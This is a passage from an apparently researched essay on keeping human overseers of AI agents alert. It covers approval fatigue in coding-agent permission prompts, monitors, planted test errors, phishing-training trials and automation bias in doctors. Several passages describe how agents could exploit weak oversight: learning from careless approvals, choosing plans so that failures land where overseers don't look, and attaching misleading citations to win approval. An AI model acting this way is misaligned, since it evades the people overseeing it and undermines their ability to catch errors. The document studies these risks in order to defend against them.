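The very good refund overseer, who catches 90% of wrong refunds and challenges 1% of sound ones, would approve 98.9% of all refunds. If 3% of an agent's requests were bad, a perfect overseer would approve 97%. Someone who refused 3% of requests at random, without reading them, would also approve 97%, but would let through 97% of the bad ones.

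Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they are willing to say no. But users might reject a plan because they prefer another approach, or because seeing it changed their mind about what they wanted. The higher rejection rate for plans therefore doesn't establish that people are better at spotting dangerous plans than dangerous commands.

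Anthropic tested whether people read permission requests by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that it was an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's action monitor, an AI model that screens commands before they run, blocked 89% of the same commands.

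Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Approval fatigue could explain the drop. Another possible explanation is that the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

With this many testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. The bigger uncertainty is whether the testers resemble developers guarding their own systems. The commands they approved couldn't damage anything they cared about, and some may have guessed this. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so we can't tell whether they missed the danger or were just very reluctant to object. The company also published the study in support of a change to its own product. The exact figure needs an independent replication,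 preferably with developers working on their own code, but testers who read the commands carefully would probably have caught more.

Many users no longer see the requests. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run practically any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. The 97% covers only the requests that remain. On 14 August, Anthropic began making the action monitor the default approver for new sessions on several of its plans, so many users now have to opt in if they want to approve each command before it runs.

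### Letting the agent run, and interrupting it

Users who let an agent act without prior approval can still oversee it by watching it and stopping it when necessary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence that people do this. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

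Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something needs redirecting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the change less weight, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubles but the increase is four interruptions per 100 turns.

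Part of the increase may also come from people making the same corrections in a different way. Users who approve every command can stop a bad one by refusing it, but users who have switched off approval requests have to interrupt the agent, and only interruptions count towards the 9%.

People interrupt for many reasons besides catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify these reasons. Nobody has counted the turns that users should have interrupted but didn't, so we can't calculate how often users interrupt when they should.

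The experienced users may also have been enthusiasts who were readier than others, even in their first week, both to trust the agent and to interrupt it. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 had averaged about five a day.

People appear to be involved less often in harder tasks. Anthropic looked at tool calls that business customers made through its public API, and estimates that a person was involved in some way in 87% of those for the simplest tasks and 67% of those for highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications too, and it couldn't see any review that happened later in a customer's own systems. The decline is plausible because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

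### Could careless approvals make agents worse?

A careless approval does its damage through the action it lets through. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it could also affect how later agents behave. This is a hypothesis, which they support with research on its separate parts and haven't tested as a whole. It goes like this:

1. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and often evaluate agents by how users respond to them.
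2. Tired or detached overseers approve quickly and accept an explanation as long as it is fluent.
3. If developers treat those approvals as evidence of success, training rewards whatever won them, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. Overseers then find it harder to scrutinise the agent's work, so their approvals become even less informative.

This can happen without any developer intending it, as long as training rewards approval when the developer wants correct action that somebody has scrutinised. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that if an agent can predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect, it could choose plans or explanations that keep its failures there.

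The user studies make parts of the argument more believable. If a developer had used participants' acceptance as the training signal in *Looks Fine to Me*, most of the silently defective solutions would have counted as successes. The checklist interface for Magentic-UI made people more confident in wrong answers without making them noticeably more accurate, so the way work is presented can increase trust in it even when it is wrong. But neither study trained an agent on these judgements, so neither tested the effect of that training.

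Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers are moving towards feedback from AI models, and take this as a further reason not to count on human feedback to correct agents. The shift also weakens their own hypothesis, because agents can't learn from approvals that developers leave out of training. An agent trained only to pass automated tests could still learn to write code like the billing function, which passed every check and ignored the refunds, so tests may not be a safer reward than a tired person's approval.

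A direct test would be to train two copies of the same agent, one on approvals from rested overseers and the other on approvals from people at the end of long sessions. Fresh overseers would then look for errors in the work of both. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, these overseers should miss a larger share of the errors made by the agent that learned from tired people. In the meantime, Mitchell and colleagues say developers should use approvals in training only if they audit them against independent measures of how well the overseers were checking.

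## Do planted errors with feedback keep overseers alert?

An organisation can rarely tell how well its overseers are checking, because it doesn't know which of the actions they approved were wrong. It can test them by planting a known error among the real cases and seeing whether they catch it. If overseers hear straight away whether they caught it, they also get practice and feedback, which real errors seldom provide. Airports already do this with baggage screeners, and psychologists have tested parts of the method in the laboratory.

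### Weapons that aren't in the bag

Baggage screeners look at X-ray images all day and almost never see a bomb. Threat image projection, or TIP, gives them something to find:

1. The software takes a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb from a library and merges it into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag.
2. The screener sees the combined image, with nothing to mark it as a test, and decides whether the bag is safe.
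3. The system immediately tells the screener that the weapon was a projection, whether they caught it or missed it. The screener can then check the bag itself, which might also contain a real weapon.
4. The system records the response, and managers use the accumulated results to judge how well each screener is doing.

Many countries require threat image projection (TIP), according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The European Union's 2015 implementing regulation on aviation security lets on-the-job TIP count as screeners' recurrent training in recognising threats if the image library is large enough and the screener uses the equipment regularly. It also normally limits screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images. In the United States, screeners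 whose monthly TIP results fall below a set standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

The public evidence from airports is weaker than TIP's popularity suggests. The same paper cites research in which screeners detected more threats at airports with TIP than at airports without it, and said that TIP made the work more engaging. But airports that adopted TIP may have differed in other ways, such as equipment or training. US performance data are secret, so outsiders can't use them to check how much detection varies between screeners or over a shift.

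### Bursts of frequent targets

Laboratory experiments can compare the same people with and without planted targets. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that bursts of frequent targets were the only remedy they tried that worked. Observers searched images of luggage for guns and knives, which were rare, and got no feedback. Partway through, they saw a burst of images, half of which contained a weapon. After each answer in the burst, they were told whether they were right, and a red circle marked any weapon.

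When weapons became rare again, observers kept reporting them more readily. The bursts shifted observers' criterion for reporting a weapon but barely changed their sensitivity, so observers raised more false alarms as well as detecting more weapons.

The effect also appears in airport screeners. *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* (Hopkin) describes a later study by Wolfe's group in which newly trained US airport officers searched five sets of simulated bags. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth, where half the bags contained one and the officers got full feedback. They found a larger share of the weapons in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. However, the test was part of their final evaluation, which gave them a strong reason to concentrate. The study also included only one set of bags after the feedback, so it can't show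 how long the improvement would last at a checkpoint.

Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, looked at longer gaps, using a phone app on which 803 people judged whether pictures showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, a type of skin cancer. Each block had 80 pictures, half or a fifth of which showed cancer, and people got feedback on every answer or on none. After a block with frequent cancers and feedback, people were more willing to answer "cancer" in the next block, by about 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, and they both caught more cancers and raised more false alarms.

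This shift was just as large in the second half of the next block as in the first, and showed no sign of fading even when more than a day separated the blocks. Wolfe assumes it must fade eventually, and compares it to learning a fact. But both blocks used the same task, and even the "rare" cancers appeared 200 times as often as the retailer's wrong refunds.

### Planted errors scattered through the work

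A burst of planted errors takes people away from their real work, which is one reason airports scatter fake weapon images through the day's X-ray scans instead. The first experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* compared the two arrangements. In it, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the real displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback to 250 real ones raised detection of the real Ts. It made no clear difference whether the extra displays came in a block or at random.

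In two later experiments, planting targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6% and from 68.7% to 74.4%, eliminating roughly a fifth to a quarter of the misses. False alarms stayed very rare. Participants were still seeing planted targets when the researchers measured these gains, so the experiments don't show what happens after planting stops.

The benefit also depended on which letters the researchers planted. In another experiment, 160 students looked for both Ts and Os, and the researchers varied the mix of planted letters.

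| Share of planted targets that were this letter | Improvement in detecting real examples of this letter, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0% | None (−0.16, not distinguishable from zero) |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often. They didn't examine more of the display when it might contain a planted target, but they did look at more of the targets. They were no better at recognising a target once they were looking straight at it.

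The refund overseer could develop a similar habit. If every planted error is an inflated amount, they may learn to glance at the amount and ignore the customer's story. The benefit can still extend to new examples of a familiar kind, since the guns and knives in Wolfe and colleagues' bursts were different from those in the real trials. We don't know how far it extends, especially for errors that have nothing visible in common.

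### Seeing the machine fail in training

Planted errors can also be used in training. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Participants could check each diagnosis against the system's own readings. Some had seen the aid fail during training, while others had only been told that it could.

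Participants who had seen the system fail checked significantly more of the relevant information before accepting later diagnoses. The researchers measured what people checked, which is useful because a detection rate alone doesn't show whether someone who missed an error was careless or checked carefully and reached the wrong conclusion. The diagnosis task is also closer to the refund overseer's job than searching for a letter is.

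But people who check more don't necessarily catch more errors. Participants who had checked little were the most likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, but some of them avoided the mistake, and 24 participants are too few to establish how many bad decisions the training would prevent. The study also didn't follow people through months of work with an aid that was nearly always right, when the lesson would be easiest to forget.

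### Why might planted errors work?

A planted error could help by making errors seem more common, by supplying feedback or by making overseers feel watched. The best scheme depends on which of these matters most. If overseers stay alert because errors seem common, an organisation has to plant a lot of them. If feedback matters most, a few well-explained misses might be enough. If overseers are mainly responding to being watched, a camera might be enough.

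The final experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tried to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of making targets seem common. Some of the 81 students got feedback on the planted targets, while the others got none and couldn't tell planted targets from real ones. Students without feedback still got better at finding the letter the researchers planted most often, so making a target seem common is apparently enough to help. Only students with feedback improved on the letter planted less often, and that result was barely significant (p = .042).

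Wolfe's melanoma study seems to conflict with this, because a block of frequent cancers without feedback had no measurable effect on the next block. This is probably because people can tell when they have found a T, but not whether they were right to call a mole cancerous. An overseer can likewise recognize that a $4,000 refund on a $40 kettle is wrong, but may learn nothing from a planted example of a fraudster's plausible story unless somebody tells them the answer.

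Ordinary work also gives lopsided feedback. Wolfe points out that when airport screeners flag a bag, a colleague opens it and they find out whether they were right, but they probably hear nothing about a weapon they miss. The refund overseer has the same problem, because customers complain when a refund is wrongly blocked but not when they receive too much. An overseer who learns from these reactions will object less and less, and feedback on missed planted errors helps correct the imbalance.

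Giving overseers feedback on every case could make them more reluctant to report errors. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Making targets rarer made people more reluctant to report them, and this shift was about one standard deviation larger in experiments that gave feedback after every answer (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.9). When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. The experiments differed in other ways too, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. Still, if 999 of every 1,000 refunds are sound, confirming each correct approval seems likely to teach overseers to approve.

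There is less evidence about the effect of feeling watched. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites an experiment in which filming people as they searched improved detection overall but didn't narrow the gap between rare and common targets. This suggests that being watched makes people try harder but doesn't correct their expectation that there is nothing to find. Feeling watched still can't be ruled out as a cause of the higher detection at airports with TIP, where poor results can send a screener to remedial training.

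### Planting errors in an agent's work

No published trial seems to have planted errors in an AI agent's work over weeks and measured whether overseers became better at catching real ones. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands measured alertness without trying to improve it, and *Looks Fine to Me* had no group without feedback.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in agents' output. Missing one would trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the overseer. An advantage is that overseers wouldn't have to notice their own tiredness, but no trial has tested the proposal.

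The refund retailer could run one by dividing its overseers at random into four groups:

- no planted errors,
- planted errors without feedback,
- planted errors with private feedback, and
- planted errors with feedback that managers can also see.

Comparing the groups would help to separate the three explanations. The retailer would have to judge success on errors outside the scheme, including kinds it never planted, because people who improved only on planted errors might just have learned to recognise them.

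Any such scheme has to meet several conditions, the first of which is realism. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that TIP images sometimes contain visual flaws or unrealistic combinations, which could make TIP less effective. Realism is harder to achieve with agents, because a bag's X-ray is one picture but the evidence about a refund is spread over an order, a payment record and perhaps a dozen emails. An overseer who opens a planted refund and finds no customer history will know at once that it is a test, and careful overseers would be the first to learn to spot tests this way because they open the records.

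One way to make convincing errors is to copy a real case and change one fact throughout. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a related classroom technique. When a student had set up a chatbot poorly, software rewrote its reply to be materially wrong but equally fluent and in the same style, and nothing on the screen revealed the change. The errors stopped once the student's set-up no longer received low ratings. Errors that stop this way suit a lesson about chatbot design, but overseers need errors they can't predict or switch off.

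A planted error must also never take effect. A projected gun can't hurt anyone, whatever the screener decides, but approving a planted refund could send real money. The retailer should therefore plant it in a copy of the record, with no connection to the payment system. It also has to prevent other consequences:

- If the overseer wants to phone the customer or freeze an account, the system must reveal the test first.
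- If the overseer presses a button that stops all fifty agents, the system must either reveal the test before the stop goes through or let the retailer accept a short interruption.
- Planted cases must stay out of the accounts, the agents' training data and any history that the agents consult, or an agent might treat a planted refund as a precedent.

Finally, the planted errors must vary enough that overseers don't learn to spot only those. The retailer could draw on its own past errors and other companies' incidents, change the mix every month and keep some kinds back for testing. This won't fully solve the problem, because the retailer can't plant kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

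### False alarms, wasted time and distrust

Planted errors may make people object more often without making them better at judging. In the earlier example, the overseer's hit rate had drifted down to 70%, with one false alarm an hour. If planted errors restored it to 90% but left sensitivity unchanged, false alarms would return to ten an hour. With one real error an hour, the retailer would catch 0.2 more errors an hour and investigate nine more sound refunds, or 45 extra false alarms for each extra error caught.

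If each investigation takes five minutes of a $30-an-hour employee's time, those 45 false alarms cost about $113. That is worth spending to catch an error that would have lost $3,960, but not one that would have lost $40. The real cost may be lower, because participants in the letter-search experiments got more hits with no more false alarms. But false alarms were so rare in that easy task that the researchers couldn't calculate the usual measures of sensitivity and criterion. Refunds involve more doubtful cases, so it would be safer to budget for the false alarms.

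Time is a bigger obstacle if the aim is to make errors seem common. In the first letter-search experiment, planted targets raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. The retailer's 1,000 actions an hour contain one serious error, so reaching 25% would take about 332 planted errors an hour and a third more reading. Nine planted errors an hour would add only four and a half minutes of reading, but they would raise the apparent error rate to just 1%, which is still low enough for a strong prevalence effect.

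A burst might therefore suit the retailer better. Each overseer could begin a shift with 40 practice refunds, half of them wrong, and get feedback on each one. At 30 seconds a refund, this would take 20 minutes, or about 4% of an eight-hour shift. The practice cases would also stay out of the live system. The retailer would still need a few planted errors later in the shift to find out whether overseers were staying alert.

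The money might also be better spent on a second reader. The 2016 study *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known cancers to a screening task didn't improve sensitivity over having two people read each case. Planted cases may still have helped, because two readers are a high standard to beat. A second reader would double the retailer's 8.3 person-hours of reading for each hour of agent work, so planted errors could be worthwhile even if they helped less. For rare actions that could do irreversible damage, the retailer can probably afford both.

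Overseers may also resent the tests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data in performance reviews. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. An overseer whose bonus depends on catching planted errors has good reason to study how they differ from real ones and to warn colleagues when one appears. Using the results to decide when someone needs a break or more practice reduces that temptation, although an employer that never acts on repeated misses leaves a known weakness in place.

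Lying to overseers about their performance would do more damage. Caruso and colleagues describe a simulated breast-screening task in which exaggerated reports of missed cancers made people too ready to see cancer. Planted errors don't require such deception. In most of the letter-search experiments, feedback followed only the planted targets, so an observant participant could have worked out which targets were planted. Detection of the real targets still improved. An employer can tell overseers that some errors are planted and roughly how often, as long as they can't identify a test refund until they have made their decision.

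## Do training, warnings and practice change what overseers do?

Employers usually try to make staff more careful through courses, reminders and warnings. Researchers have tested these most thoroughly with fake phishing emails. These emails are a kind of planted error, but employees, unlike airport screeners, usually get feedback only if they fall for one.

### Three large phishing trials

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial at UC San Diego Health, a US hospital system. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reported a trial at a large logistics, finance and transport company. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tried to reproduce the earlier findings at a US financial technology firm. All three trials assigned training at random.

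| | Ho and colleagues | Lain and colleagues | Rozema and Davis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 19,789 | 14,733 | 12,511 |
| Length | 8 months | 15 months | One test within three months of training |
| Fake emails per person | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Training | Web page or interactive exercise after each click | Optional web page after falling for an email | Compulsory lecture and quiz, with or without exercises |
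| Effect of training | 1.7 percentage points fewer clicks | 16% more clicks | No clear difference |

The hospital trial is the most favourable to training. People who clicked on a fake link saw an ordinary error page if they were in the control group, and one of four kinds of training if they were not. Averaged across the emails, roughly 14% of the control group clicked, compared with 12% of the trained groups. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the differences between emails. The email about an Outlook password got clicks from 1.8% of people, while the one about vacation policy got clicks from 30.8%.

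People completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who started one and gave up, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people who finished a page of plain text showed no such benefit. But answering every question in an exercise takes more commitment than scrolling to the bottom of a page, so the two groups of finishers may have differed from the start.

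In the trial by Lain and colleagues, training seems to have made participants more likely to fall for fake emails. The company sent half of them to a training page whenever they fell for one. Over the 15 months, this half clicked 3,593 times and the other half 3,087 times. The training group also took 27% more dangerous actions, such as entering a password. One possible reason is that the page gave people a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them. Nobody had to read the page, so the result doesn't rule out that people learn from training they finish.

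Making training compulsory may not be enough, however. UC San Diego Health also required a yearly security course. People who had completed it in the past month clicked about as often as people whose last course was more than a year ago. The comparison wasn't randomised, so people who put off the course may have differed in other ways.

Rozema and Davis tested compulsory training in a randomised trial. About 10.5% of trained employees clicked in a test email, compared with 9.8% of untrained ones. The title of their paper claims more than this result supports. Because the firm needed nearly everyone to complete the training, the control group had only 462 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 points fewer clicks to 3.5 points more. The trial could have missed an effect as large as the one at the hospital. Each employee also took the training once and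 received one test email, so the trial provides little evidence about continual reinforcement.

### Evidence in favour of training

Older studies are more encouraging. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists several in which training improved performance or participants retained what they had learned for a week or two. Most of these studies had between 30 and a few hundred participants. Many of the early experiments used volunteers in a laboratory. In one that Ho and colleagues describe, participants spent 15 minutes on the material, far longer than most hospital staff did. Training may therefore work reasonably well on people who pay attention to it, but be of little help if the problem is that people ignore the training.

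*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain and Jost, 2024) found that training helped mainly by reminding people that phishing exists. Employees rarely read the content, and even those who fell for the most phishing emails seemed to lack attention more than knowledge. Ho and colleagues report that people in the same study who received training did no better than those who received only an email warning about the consequences of failing again.

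If attention is the problem, it may be better to train attention directly. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which some participants learned rules for recognising phishing and others learned "mindfulness" (pausing to consider what the sender is asking for and why). Ten days later, the mindfulness group was less likely to fall for a fake request for university passwords than the rules group or an untrained group. But ten days is a short time, and the participants faced only one test.

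Promising early results can also shrink. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), a poster by Rozema and Davis based on about 4,000 people at a financial technology firm, reported that interactive training raised the phishing reporting rate by 37%. In their full study, 9.9% of the interactive group and 8.9% of the control group reported the fake email, a difference that was not statistically significant.

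Training companies claim much larger benefits than the independent trials found. In KnowBe4's 2025 benchmarking report, for example, the share of staff who failed the company's phishing tests fell from about a third to about 4% after a year of training. But this before-and-after comparison has no untrained group, and the later emails may have been easier to spot. If the hospital had switched from the vacation email to the password email, clicks would have dropped by 94% even if staff had learned nothing.

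### Reports from staff, and warnings on the screen

An organisation doesn't need every employee to notice an attack if one person's report can protect the rest. In the 15-month trial, employees reported about 9% of the fake emails, using a button in their email program. Lain and colleagues concluded that this was enough to detect a new phishing campaign within minutes of its launch, and that staff kept reporting throughout. But Rozema and Davis found that only 9 of the 17 emails they could analyse were reported before anyone clicked on them.

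Something similar could help the refund retailer. If a bad update makes all fifty agents overpay in the same way, the first overseer to notice can alert the others. But if only one overseer sees a $4,000 refund, nobody else can catch their mistake.

Warnings on the emails worked far better than training. Lain and colleagues gave some participants a short banner saying that an email looked suspicious, others a longer banner listing the reasons, and the rest no banner. People clicked on about 10% of the fake emails that had no banner, 3.6% of those with the short banner and 3.3% of those with the long one. The difference between the two banners could be due to chance, so people may have needed only a signal to look again.

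This is harder in practice than it was in the experiment, where every fake email sent to the groups with banners carried one. A real filter misses some attacks, and people who rely on its banners may be less careful with emails that don't have one. Skitka's students made this kind of mistake when their automated aid failed to announce an event.

### Training people to use AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025 that tested whether doctors trained in the use of AI would still follow its bad advice. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors got recommendations with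 no errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

The doctors who got faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower. About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

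Automation bias may explain only part of this drop. The comparison group got correct advice, which may have helped them solve cases they would have got wrong alone. Doctors given faulty advice lacked this help, even if they ignored the advice completely. To separate the effect of faulty advice from the lack of correct advice, the trial would have needed a third group that diagnosed the cases without AI.

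Bad advice still misled some of the trained doctors, though training may have made them less vulnerable. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, required every doctor to complete the training first, so there was no untrained group for comparison. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students that also began with a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations. To measure how much such lessons help, researchers would have to give the same faulty advice to people who hadn't been trained.

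Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether cues about ChatGPT's accuracy help doctors already trained in AI. Seventy-two doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each case. The ratings came from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

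It isn't clear which of the cues helped. The general accuracy figure may have done little, because Skitka's students followed wrong instructions even though they underrated their aid. Like the email banners, the traffic lights gave people new information about the specific case. But doctors who did better because of the lights may have been following a second machine instead of thinking harder. If all the models made the same mistake, the light would be green even though the answer was wrong.

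Explanations of the AI's reasoning seem to be a weaker safeguard. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Another way to make people think is to ask for their own answer before showing them the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment and note that it also leaves a record for auditors. At the retailer, an overseer would see the customer's message, the order and the payment record, and enter the amount they would refund. The system would show the agent's proposal only after that. An overseer who has just typed $40 is unlikely to miss a proposed refund of $4,000, and the software can also compare the two figures.

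Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea and two related ones with 199 people who made decisions with AI advice. Some participants had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it and some saw it only if they asked. These designs, called cognitive forcing, reduced overreliance on the AI compared with showing people its advice and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others, so the designs may be least useful for the overseers who most need them.

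Studies of doctors give mixed support to putting the person's judgement first. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one, but were more open to wrong suggestions when they saw them early and without much help interpreting them. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI as either a first or a second opinion than with conventional resources. This suggests that seeing good advice first can be harmless or even useful, but an average across cases can hide what happens when the advice is wrong.

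Recording an answer also doesn't stop people from changing it for a bad reason. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions unaided and then with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model gave wrong advice, doctors resisted it 92% of the time if it came without a supporting citation, but only 35% if it came with one. The doctors judged whether a source supported the advice, so those already persuaded may have judged the sources more generously. Even so, an agent that attaches a convincing but irrelevant receipt to a bad refund could probably change an overseer's first judgement.

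If thinking first doubled the 30 seconds that the retailer's overseers spend on each action, they would need nearly 17 person-hours for every hour of the agents' work. The retailer could reserve it for large refunds. If 2% of actions were refunds of more than $500, overseers would think first about 20 actions an hour, which would add only ten minutes of work to each hour.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking overseers short questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what evidence would change your mind?" This suggestion is untested. An overseer who answers the same question many times a day could easily start pasting in the same reply. If the question asks for a specific amount, the answer is harder to fake because the system can check it.

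### Practising without the machine

None of these prompts helps an overseer who can no longer recognise the right answer. Airlines have faced this problem for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying. In a 2013 safety alert on manual flight operations, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly from a dangerous state. It encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and to let pilots practise it on ordinary flights when their workload is low.

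Pilots may lose some skills faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, even when they said they didn't practise these skills often. The pilots had more trouble with tasks that required thinking, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Those whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

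This is a small study, and it didn't compare practice schedules. But an overseer's job consists almost entirely of the kind of thinking the pilots found difficult, and clicking "approve" or "reject" doesn't exercise that thinking. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, or rotate between working with and without it. At the retailer, each overseer could decide 30 refunds a week from the original records. At two minutes each, this would take an hour, or 2.5% of a 40-hour week.

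Unaided work may not be enough to maintain skill without feedback. The Polish doctors whose detection of adenomas fell were still doing some colonoscopies without AI, so if they did lose skill, those examinations didn't prevent it. A doctor who overlooks a growth usually gets no immediate sign of the mistake. Refund overseers have the same problem, so the retailer should give them some refunds whose correct outcome it has already established and tell them when they get one wrong.

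### Who gains from an approval?

Overseers also need a reason to look for errors. UC San Diego Health had assured staff in the phishing trial that their results wouldn't affect their employment, so the trial tested training on people who had little incentive to learn from it.

*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people were less likely to rely uncritically on an automated aid when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. It is harder to hold people accountable for accuracy at work, where employers rarely know which decisions were right.

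Research on patent examiners suggests that reviewers can become less careful when they have to work faster. US examiners get less time for each application when they are promoted. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed examiners through a series of promotions and found that after each one they scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. The additional patents tended to be of below-average quality. Comparing the same people before and after promotion rules out many other explanations, although examiners also gain experience and seniority over that time.

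Paying overseers by the case would create similar pressure. If the retailer paid 25 cents per refund instead of $30 an hour, someone who read each refund for 30 seconds would still earn $30 an hour, but someone who skimmed each one for ten seconds would earn $90. The retailer could add a bonus for each error caught, so that careful readers earn as much as skimmers. Reading carefully takes 20 extra seconds, in which a skimmer could earn another 50 cents. If skimming catches nothing, careful reading catches 90% of errors, and one refund in 1,000 contains an error, the bonus would have to be about $556. A bonus that large would tempt people to object to anything doubtful, so the retailer would do better to pay by the hour and drop the speed target.

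An overseer may also benefit directly from approving what they review. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the audit reforms were introduced together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

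Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that AI agents not be overseen by people who benefit from having the agent's work approved. The retailer could follow this recommendation by keeping its overseers separate from the team whose target is to clear the refund queue. The recommendation is harder to apply when someone uses an agent for their own work. A programmer who approves a command gets their code sooner, and is usually the only person watching. The employer may have to require someone else's approval for the riskiest actions.

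### Does reinforcement have to be continuous?

Courses, practice, warnings and incentives address different weaknesses, and they have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| What the overseer lacks | Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what can go wrong | Courses and interactive exercises | Small or no benefit in large phishing trials; no untrained group in the trial of AI-trained doctors |
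| Skill at the underlying work | Regular unaided practice with feedback | Mostly indirect, from aviation |
| Attention at the right moment | Reminders, specific warnings and deciding first | Large effect for email banners, moderate for traffic lights; deciding first reduces overreliance but people dislike it |
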